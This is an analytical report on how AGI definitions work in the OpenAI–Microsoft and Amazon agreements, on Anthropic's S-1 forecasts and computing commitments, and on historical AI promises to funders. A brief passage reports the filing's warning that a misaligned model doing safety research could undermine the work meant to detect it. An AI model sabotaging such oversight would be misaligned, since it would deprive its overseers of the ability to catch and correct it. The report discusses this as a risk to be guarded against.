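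Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from an advertising system that can do nothing else. A system that outperformed people at most work might earn very little if five competitors sold something similar at cost. The test makes more sense as a commercial term, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could pay the early investors in full. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, which is close to the threshold.

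The test was also less exact than it looks, because it depended on what OpenAI's systems were able to earn, not what they had earned. To settle whether AGI existed, the companies would have had to agree on a business forecast. If one system made a profit of $5 billion a year, OpenAI could argue that profits would double annually and pass $100 billion in total within five years. Microsoft could reply that competitors would catch up in two years.

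Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI* compares the test with projections that OpenAI might lose $44 billion before first making a profit in 2029. If the test had required profits already earned, OpenAI probably could not have met it until the 2030s, however capable its models were, but the reported wording did not rule out an earlier claim.

OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI early under the 2023 agreement, but the profit test helped Microsoft by making an early declaration harder to defend. By 2025, Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely anyway. Windows Central noted that Microsoft could sue for bad faith, but that this might lead to lengthy litigation.

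### The expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. They amended the agreement in April 2026. The table compares the terms published in OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
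| Exclusivity of Microsoft's licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host the service through which developers use OpenAI's models | Until AGI | Ended, though new products normally go to Microsoft's cloud first |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
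| Limits on the computing power Microsoft may use if it builds AGI with OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies did not disclose the panel's members or criteria, or how they defined AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* asked who would choose the members. That choice could have decided the result, because labour economists might have asked how many jobs the system could do, while computer scientists might have tested it on unfamiliar puzzles.

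The panel protected Microsoft against an early declaration, but the published terms gave Microsoft no way to start the process if OpenAI never declared AGI. OpenAI had little reason to wait, though, because verification would have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusivity. Before 2030, verification would also have ended Microsoft's access to research methods.

Microsoft still gained from a late date on all these points, but an early one would have hurt it less than before. Microsoft would keep the models and products through 2032 in any case. A declaration would also have freed it from the limits on computing power. As a shareholder, it would have benefited from some of the money OpenAI saved.

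On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and others, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The revenue share was also unchanged and included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies. The statement did not include the definition, so outsiders still could not tell whether the panel would apply the Charter's wording, the $100 billion test or something else. The Amazon partnership also gave OpenAI more to gain from declaring AGI early, because sales through Amazon would add to the revenue it had to share.

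### What the date was worth

According to press reports, OpenAI pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. The example below uses that rate and assumes that OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion in 2026 and rises by $25 billion a year to $150 billion in 2030. These revenue figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Payments would be $10 billion in 2026 and rise by $5 billion a year to $30 billion in 2030.

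The example uses a cap of $38 billion for the April 2026 terms. Mint attributes that figure to The Information and adds that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The example also assumes that only payments from the start of 2026 count towards the cap.

| If a panel verified AGI at the end of | Total payments from 2026, October 2025 terms | Total payments from 2026, April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
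| 2026 | $10 billion | $38 billion |
| 2027 | $25 billion | $38 billion |
| 2028 | $45 billion | $38 billion |
| 2029 | $70 billion | $38 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | $38 billion |

Under the October terms, verifying AGI at the end of 2027 instead of 2028 would have saved OpenAI $20 billion, or about $1.7 billion a month. Microsoft would have lost the same amount in payments. If OpenAI's value rose by the amount it kept, Microsoft's 27% stake would have gained $5.4 billion, reducing Microsoft's net loss to $14.6 billion.

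Under the April terms, the date of AGI does not affect the payments. OpenAI would reach the cap in late August 2028 and then stop paying. Microsoft therefore receives more than under the old terms if a panel would have verified AGI before then, and less if it would have done so later.

### Why vague triggers cause disputes

Other industries also write contracts in which large payments depend on uncertain events. The Reuters commentary compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds. Investors who buy such a bond earn interest, but lose some or all of their money to the insurer if a specified disaster happens. Early bonds were often unclear about what they covered. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular location.

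Buyers of biotech companies face a similar problem when they cannot agree with the seller on what an experimental drug is worth. They often promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug by a certain date. The FDA reviews drugs under rules that do not depend on the merger. The AGI panel, by contrast, would have made a new kind of decision for two companies with billions of dollars at stake.

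A precise trigger can fail to match the loss it is supposed to cover. A hurricane might wreck a port while the nearest wind gauge stays just below the required speed, and the insurer would then get nothing from the bond. Insurers can accept some of these mismatches in return for a result that nobody can dispute. OpenAI and Microsoft had no comparable way to measure AGI. Reuters lists several questions that the Charter's definition leaves open, including how to value many jobs and whether anyone can measure a system's performance before people use it in the real world. Researchers at Google had made a similar criticism in 2023.

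The two chief executives disagreed publicly about AGI. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. Nadella, who runs Microsoft, had earlier dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the benchmark instead. The revenue share could have ended almost immediately if the panel had agreed with Altman, but OpenAI might have kept paying for decades if the panel had insisted on Nadella's benchmark. Altman's remark evidently did not count as a declaration under the contract, since the revenue share was still in effect in February.

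When OpenAI announced the April 2026 terms, it said it wanted more flexibility and certainty. It did not mention AGI, but wrote that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this to mean the AGI condition was gone. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also called the phrase an apparent reference to the AGI clause, and said the payment rate remained 20%.

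A planned share listing gave both companies a reason to prefer calendar dates. Investors would struggle to value a company that might stop paying out a fifth of its revenue depending on how a panel interpreted an unpublished definition. With an end date and a cap, they can estimate the total payments from a revenue forecast. The change also removed OpenAI's largest financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft's largest reason to resist. When Altman predicted in August 2026 that OpenAI would have AGI internally by the end of the year, the revenue payments no longer depended on AGI.

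A small part of the AGI clause may survive. OpenAI did not say in April whether Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods still end when a panel verifies AGI. If they do, an early declaration would still benefit OpenAI until the end of 2030.

### Amazon's $35 billion commitment

Amazon may have agreed to a different kind of AGI condition, under which it would pay OpenAI when AGI arrived. *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, 25 February 2026) cited three people involved in the deal who had communicated with OpenAI executives. According to Reuters' summary of that report, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a share listing. The companies were still negotiating.

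Amazon disclosed the signed terms two days later. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) confirms both amounts and the listing condition, but refers only to "specified milestones" where the press had reported an AGI milestone. The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), uses the term "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon removed the definition from the published version. Neither public version mentions AGI. The undisclosed condition could be AGI, but it could equally be a revenue figure or something else.

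Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire, a technology news site, took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But the reported condition would have triggered a payment when OpenAI reached AGI, rather than stopping the deal, so Altman's statement could be true even if the condition existed.

An AGI milestone would have mattered less to Amazon than one might expect for a $35 billion purchase, because Amazon could also choose to buy the shares early at a fixed price of about $688 each. If OpenAI reached AGI and its shares became worth more than that, Amazon would want to buy them anyway. Requiring Amazon to buy would help OpenAI most if it met the milestone but investors still valued its shares at less than $688.

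The obligation was due to expire at the end of 2028, but Amazon had paid in full by early August 2026, according to *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026). Drecksler, who edits an e-commerce newsletter, cites a securities filing showing payments of $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon did not say which milestones, if any, OpenAI had met.

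Amazon may have bought the shares voluntarily, which it could do in instalments. A funding event would normally have required it to buy all the remaining shares within five business days of OpenAI's notice. However, the contract also allowed a compulsory purchase in stages if the law initially permitted only part of it, so the two payments do not prove that Amazon bought voluntarily. Later in August, Altman told TIME that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI, which makes an AGI milestone an unlikely reason for the payments.

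### Inferring a timeline from a contract

It is tempting to use the money in these agreements to work out when the companies expected AGI. In the revenue example, Microsoft gave up payments that would have totalled $25 billion if a panel verified AGI at the end of 2027, or $100 billion if it did so at the end of 2030. It accepted $38 billion instead. If those were the only two possible dates and nothing else had changed, the exchange would be fair when the probability p of the earlier date satisfied

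25p + 100(1 − p) = 38

which makes p about 83%. But this is not a sound estimate of what Microsoft believed. In the same negotiation, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and gave up its exclusive licence. It also avoided a possible lawsuit and helped to prepare a share listing that could raise the value of its stake. Outsiders don't know what Microsoft thought each of these was worth. Even if they did, the calculation would give the chance that a panel would verify AGI, which is different from the chance that AGI would exist.

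The agreements are better evidence of what each company wanted to protect than of when it expected AGI. OpenAI gave Microsoft a narrower licence in 2019 so that OpenAI could keep control of AGI. In 2025, Microsoft secured rights to models built after AGI. If losing access to those models would have cost Microsoft $100 billion, removing a 5% chance of that loss would have been worth $5 billion. Microsoft could therefore have wanted these rights whether it thought AGI was imminent or unlikely before 2032.

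In his CNBC interview, Altman said OpenAI was no longer making deals that ended when AGI arrived, because AGI was a "near-term thing". Two months later, OpenAI removed the AGI condition from its revenue share. But in the example, if OpenAI had been certain that a panel would verify AGI by the end of 2027, keeping the old terms would have saved it $13 billion. OpenAI may have doubted that a panel would agree so soon, or decided that a successful share listing and the freedom to sell through other cloud companies were worth more.

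## Spending commitments and what investors are told

OpenAI and Microsoft's revenue share no longer depends on AGI, but developers' contracts still contain many dates. The largest contracts are for computing power, and their dates determine when the developer must pay. Anthropic had to disclose its contracts, plans and risks when it registered to sell shares. Readers can compare those disclosures with what its leaders say about timing elsewhere.

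### Powerful AI in Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June 2026. It made the filing public on 26 October and added most of the missing figures in an amendment on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. In a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". The description otherwise resembles the one in Amodei's 2024 essay. It doesn't say when powerful AI will arrive, although Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

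In its IPO filing, Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as both a plan and a danger. After a close reading, thezvi concluded that "closing the loop" in this way is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The risks it lists include models that pass on flaws to their successors and models that arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

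The coverage of the amended filing gives no date more specific than "soon". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic may soon reach its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". The warning concerns future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data and admitted it had not always noticed such accelerations immediately. Crossing the threshold would mean that AI had greatly sped up research, which could happen well before powerful AI exists.

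Outside the filing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was more specific. In May 2026, he gave a chance of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is vaguer, and its timeline gives the date for closing the loop as "20XX?". On the day the shares began trading, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade", as quoted in Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), but he did not say when that decade might begin.

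### Why a prospectus contains few forecasts

US securities law gives companies good reason to leave a date for powerful AI out of a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that underwrote the offering if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company is liable even for an honest mistake.

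Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If the price had fallen to $50 when investors sued, they could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion for all 980 million shares in the offering. The defendants could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

A date for powerful AI would be an opinion about the future, which the law treats more leniently than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But investors can sue if the company did not hold the opinion, or if the opinion was misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. If a company wrote that it expected powerful AI in early 2027 while its research planners were working to a median date of 2031, it could be liable for leaving out the planners' date.

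Companies that already file regular reports with the SEC have more protection. A safe harbour that Congress created in 1995 blocks private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. An older SEC rule, Rule 175, does cover forecasts in a first prospectus, unless investors show that the company lacked a reasonable basis or good faith. Rule 175 may not protect a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because experts disagree about the date by decades. After its offering, Anthropic can give the same date on a quarterly earnings call with much less legal risk.

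The disclosure rules can also lead a company to say more. A prospectus must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. If Anthropic's budget for 2028 assumed that powerful AI would multiply its revenue, investors could argue that it should have told them. The lack of a date therefore suggests that its financial plans do not depend on a particular year, but the evidence is weak because its lawyers could reasonably decide that the arrival of powerful AI is too uncertain to count as a known trend.

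The law also restricts publicity. Section 5 of the 1933 act bars a company from offering shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and a confidential draft does not count as a filing. The SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Rule 135 allows a short notice with basic facts. Anthropic wrote in its notice of 1 June that it had not yet set the number of shares or the price, and that the notice was not an offer to sell securities. Rule 169 lets a company that is not yet public keep releasing factual information that it regularly gives to customers, but does not cover forecasts.

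Clark made his prediction before Anthropic submitted its draft, but the company's founders kept discussing AI progress afterwards. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, another founder, replied publicly to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, but gave no date for powerful AI.

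The same rules encourage companies to write long lists of warnings, because investors will struggle to argue that a company hid a danger it described. Anthropic devoted 94 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks. Anthropic's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is more unusual, but it contains no probability or date either.

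### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic was much more precise about its computing contracts. The table shows the five with the largest stated amounts, using terms Tom's Hardware collected from the October filing. Each yearly average is the contract's total divided by its length in years, except for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose figure is the full monthly fee times twelve.

| Supplier | Total | Ends | Average a year | Can Anthropic cancel? |
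|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five years after each lease starts | $32.2 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | $37.2 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | $15.6 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
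| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | $6.8 billion | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver |
| All five | About $551 billion | | $103 billion | |

The Amazon contract, which began in May 2026, commits Anthropic to a minimum of $110 billion by April 2036. If Anthropic had used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by then, it would still owe the remaining $30 billion, according to Mint's *Explained*. The SpaceXAI agreement is far more flexible, because either side can cancel after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which it expected to happen in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The other contracts average about $66 billion a year.

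In a draft Reuters saw in September, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. By late October, the amounts for the same six partners added up to about $571 billion, mainly because the maximum for SpaceXAI had risen from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion and the minimum for Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

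thezvi put the total at roughly $800 billion, and The New York Times counted up to $807 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*. Adding the two cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and up to $150 billion of Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031, to the $571 billion gives the higher figure. As IBTimes UK warned about an identical estimate from MarketWatch, such totals mix firm commitments with potential spending.

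Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion, from the November amendment, excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company may have to pay under agreements without a fixed dollar commitment, according to The National Law Review. The press totals included some such agreements, so they cover a slightly different set of contracts from the official total.

### How much revenue the contracts require

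Whether the $69.8 billion due within twelve months is a heavy burden depends on how one measures revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, half the amount due. But Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by 31 October, more than the amount due.

Anthropic calculates annualised revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. This suits a fast-growing company better than last year's sales would, but it magnifies temporary changes. If customers spent an extra $1 billion in usage fees on one-off projects during those 28 days, the annualised figure would rise by $13 billion.

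The bills will also grow as suppliers deliver more capacity. The table below shows the estimated revenue Anthropic would need to cover the five largest contracts, at their average cost of $103 billion a year, and how fast its revenue would have to grow to reach that level by the end of 2028. The second row allows for partner fees and marketing, which took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The third keeps computing at 55% of revenue, its share in the same period.

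| What revenue has to cover | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from $81 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The five contracts alone | $103 billion | 12% |
| The contracts, partner fees and marketing | $127 billion | 23% |
| The contracts at 55% of revenue | $187 billion | 47% |

These growth rates are low by Anthropic's recent standards. Its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times its revenue for the same period of 2025. But the calculation leaves out interest on the Broadcom leases and all the smaller contracts. It also assumes that payments are spread evenly over time. In the October filing, Anthropic expected part of its committed spending to fall before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK.

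Anthropic's annual payments depend heavily on how the roughly $826 billion remaining after the first twelve months is divided between those periods. If a third of it fell due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic would owe about $85 billion a year. If two thirds did, it would owe about $169 billion a year and would need annual revenue of about $308 billion to keep computing at 55% of revenue.

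Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and analysts at Goldman Sachs do not expect it to generate positive free cash flow over a full year until 2030, according to Mint. Anthropic has warned that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

### Revenue by a certain year, with or without AGI

A long computing contract is evidence that a developer expects large revenues by particular years. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to forecast demand at least that far ahead, and its minimum payments to Amazon run to 2036. To earn enough to cover these commitments, it will probably need better models than it has now, since customers can move to a competitor whose models improve faster.

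Earning $187 billion a year may not require powerful AI. For example, employers could provide that income by paying about $520 a month per worker for AI used by 30 million office workers. They might pay that for a system that writes reliable code and drafts contracts but cannot run a laboratory or work alone for weeks. On the other hand, powerful AI might not bring in enough money if several developers built it at about the same time and competed on price.

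Anthropic's financing terms follow the same pattern, with published conditions that concern revenue and hardware. Anthropic may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can convert into shares, to help cover its lease payments. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13%, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune report. That would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount, and Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount to the market price. A slow year for sales could therefore cost Anthropic billions of dollars even if its research was ahead of schedule. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

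The main danger is that revenue is far less certain than the bills. Many customers can spend less or leave at any time, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If all five left, annualised revenue would fall from $81 billion to about $61 billion, less than the $69.8 billion due within a year.

Cash gives Anthropic time to recover from such a shock. Its IPO and the private placement left it with about $230 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That would cover a shortfall of $40 billion a year for nearly six years. Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company has indicated that it probably won't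 sell more equity for the foreseeable future, so it expects revenue and borrowing to cover the rest. It could survive even if powerful AI arrived several years after the dates its leaders have given, provided its ordinary products kept selling.

### Is capital spending a forecast?

Some people treat capital spending as a forecast. A non-cancellable contract can ruin a company if the expected date is wrong, whereas a chief executive loses nothing by giving a wrong date in an interview. Most of Anthropic's computing also goes to research and internal use, so its purchases depend partly on how valuable it expects future models to be. A company that believed AI was about to stop improving would be unlikely to sign these contracts.

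But one cannot work out a date, or even a high probability, from the amount spent. Suppose a developer can buy capacity for $100 billion. If powerful AI arrives by 2030, the capacity will be worth $1,000 billion to the developer. Otherwise it will be worth $60 billion, from selling ordinary AI services. The developer breaks even when the probability p of powerful AI by 2030 satisfies

1,000p + 60(1 − p) = 100

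which makes p about 4%. A developer with a median date of 2045 could rationally make the purchase. If ordinary services were worth more than $100 billion, it would make sense even with no chance of powerful AI.

The break-even probability is lower still if other companies share the losses. Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt for a $63 billion purchase of equipment that Anthropic will lease. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. In the example above, the developer would lose $40 billion if powerful AI did not arrive by 2030. If suppliers and lenders took half of that loss, the break-even probability would fall to about 2%.

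Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, object that treating investment as evidence about timelines is circular. Developers raise money partly by describing what AI will soon be able to do, and then spend it on chips. If forecasters treat the spending as new evidence that AGI is near, they count the developers' original belief twice. Counting suppliers separately can multiply the error. An analyst might see Anthropic's contract with Google, Google's new data centres and Broadcom's chip production as three independent signs of confidence, although all three could depend largely on Anthropic's estimate of its own future demand.

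Money also circulates between Anthropic and its cloud suppliers. If a supplier invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on that supplier's cloud services, both companies report more activity, but the spending is weaker evidence of demand than $10 billion from an unrelated customer would be.

The other objection is that companies also spend because their rivals do. In the earlier example, suppose a developer without the new capacity would lose $50 billion of existing business to a competitor. Buying the capacity loses only $40 billion if powerful AI does not arrive, so the developer should buy even if it thinks powerful AI is impossible. If the competitor reasons the same way, both spend $100 billion to protect their existing business.

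Anthropic's filing gives some support to this explanation. According to thezvi, the company says it will lose to its competitors if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. In the September draft, it also told investors that the supply of computing power would be the main limit on future AI, according to CNA. A developer that expects chips to be scarce has reason to reserve them before its rivals do, regardless of when it expects powerful AI. The commitments are good evidence that Anthropic expects strong demand for several years, but they reveal little about whether it expects powerful AI in 2027, 2032 or later.

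### OpenAI's spending and its delayed listing

OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a share offering, but Altman then said it would not happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The outlet noted widespread doubts at the time about an AI bubble. OpenAI can keep its draft registration statement private for now, because a company that files confidentially does not have to publish it until 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares to investors.

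This makes OpenAI's commitments harder to analyse. Its Stargate project is a $500 billion infrastructure plan, but OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. The total is therefore not comparable to the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay. To estimate how fast OpenAI's revenue must grow, an outsider would need to know its share of the cost, when the payments fall due and which contracts it can cancel.

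While OpenAI remains private, nobody can sue it under Section 11 over a prospectus, because no registration statement has taken effect. The general ban on securities fraud still covers what it tells private investors, but to win a suit they would have to prove that OpenAI misled them knowingly or recklessly, which is much harder than proving that a prospectus contained a material error.

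## Earlier technologies promised to funders

Researchers and companies raised money for unfinished technologies, and gave dates for them, long before Anthropic signed its computing contracts. Sociologists have a theory that such promises bring in money, the money creates obligations, and the obligations turn into deadlines. Four well-known cases provide a rough test of the theory: early AI research and the British cuts of 1973, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, self-driving cars, and Moore's law.

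### From promise to deadline

The theory belongs to the sociology of expectations. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, argue that expectations about a technology's future attract investors and allies, and help each participant predict what the others will do. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think this matters most before a technology reaches the market, when investors have to keep funding it before anyone has demonstrated its practical value.

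Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the 2006 article, had described the mechanism in his 1993 doctoral thesis, *Promising Technology*. Researchers announce that something is possible. If funders and rivals come to share the expectation, they put it on their agendas and set aside money for it. The researchers then have to deliver what they had only suggested.

Suppose a laboratory tells a ministry that machines could translate technical documents within ten years, and the ministry grants it $50 million. The ministry has to justify the grant to the treasury, so it asks the laboratory for a working vocabulary of 10,000 words by the third year. The laboratory's next payment now depends on meeting that target and deadline, though nobody had mentioned either before the grant.

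Industry analysts such as Gartner sell expectations about technology. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams studied these firms in *The business of expectations* (2010) and called them "promissory organizations". Companies pay them for advice on which technologies and suppliers to back, years before anyone can check the forecasts. If an analyst tells a thousand clients that a type of software will be standard in three years, many of them will budget for it and suppliers will start building it, so the forecast helps to make itself true.

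If the theory is right, promises should attract funding, deadlines should appear after the funding arrives, and missing a deadline should have negative consequences. The historical cases support the first prediction much better than the third.

### Ten-year predictions and the British cuts

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the speech with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

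They had some grounds for confidence. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), a blog post that reproduces much of the speech, shows that they had already written a program that found proofs of theorems. Other computers designed small electric motors to customers' specifications and played a fair game of checkers. But the chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

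The mathematician Richard Bellman called Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and they answered him point by point in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958). Missing their 1967 date for a computer winning at chess did not visibly harm their careers. They shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. They had made the predictions to fellow researchers at a dinner, and there is no sign that any grant depended on the chess prediction coming true.

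Britain's Science Research Council had helped to establish Edinburgh University's AI department with a large grant in the 1960s. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that by the early 1970s the council was worried that AI research was not producing the promised results. Edinburgh was also asking for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion.

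Lighthill spent two months on his survey, which the council published with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He wrote that people had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes, and that no part of it had produced the major impact they had promised. Machine translation was the most notorious disappointment, because funders had spent enormous sums on it for very little useful result. In 1972, respected scientists still wrote to him that all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out before relying on these.

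He also had a technical reason for doubt, the combinatorial explosion. If a program can choose among 30 moves at each step, looking ten steps ahead means checking about 590 trillion sequences (30¹⁰). A computer twice as fast can look only about 0.2 steps further (log 2 / log 30). Programmers could avoid most of the search by building in detailed human knowledge of a subject, but the program then worked only on that subject.

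Lighthill supported research on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but was much more sceptical of the general research that linked the two, including work on robots. Edinburgh's Freddy robot could assemble objects from a heap of parts by the time the project ended in February 1973. Michie (1990) recalls in *Lighthill 17 years on* that the collapse of funding drove many trained researchers abroad. Howe (2007) writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that British academics lost confidence in AI for about a decade.

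The field's missed predictions gave the council a respectable reason for the cuts, but probably not its only one. Howe, who later led the Edinburgh department, writes that the council ordered the review because it had heard about quarrels among the senior staff. Michie, who founded the Edinburgh group and was hardly neutral, points out that in June 1972 the council's own computing committee had earmarked machine intelligence for more support. Bushell writes that Lighthill was given strong guidance about what to find, and that the council seemed concerned about the cost of American computers.

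The cuts also hurt people who had never made the predictions. Lighthill acknowledged that the publicised claims went beyond what most researchers expected, and that their failure had embarrassed those researchers. A scientist could therefore gain attention by making a bold forecast, while colleagues shared the consequences when it failed.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, after a three-year study, and planned to finish in about ten years. Its engineers were to build computers that carried out many operations in parallel and drew conclusions by formal logic. At an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, the planners had described abilities such machines might eventually have, such as conversing in ordinary language and translating with a vocabulary of 100,000 words at 90% accuracy.

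*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The investment works out to roughly $420,000 per engineer per year, including equipment.

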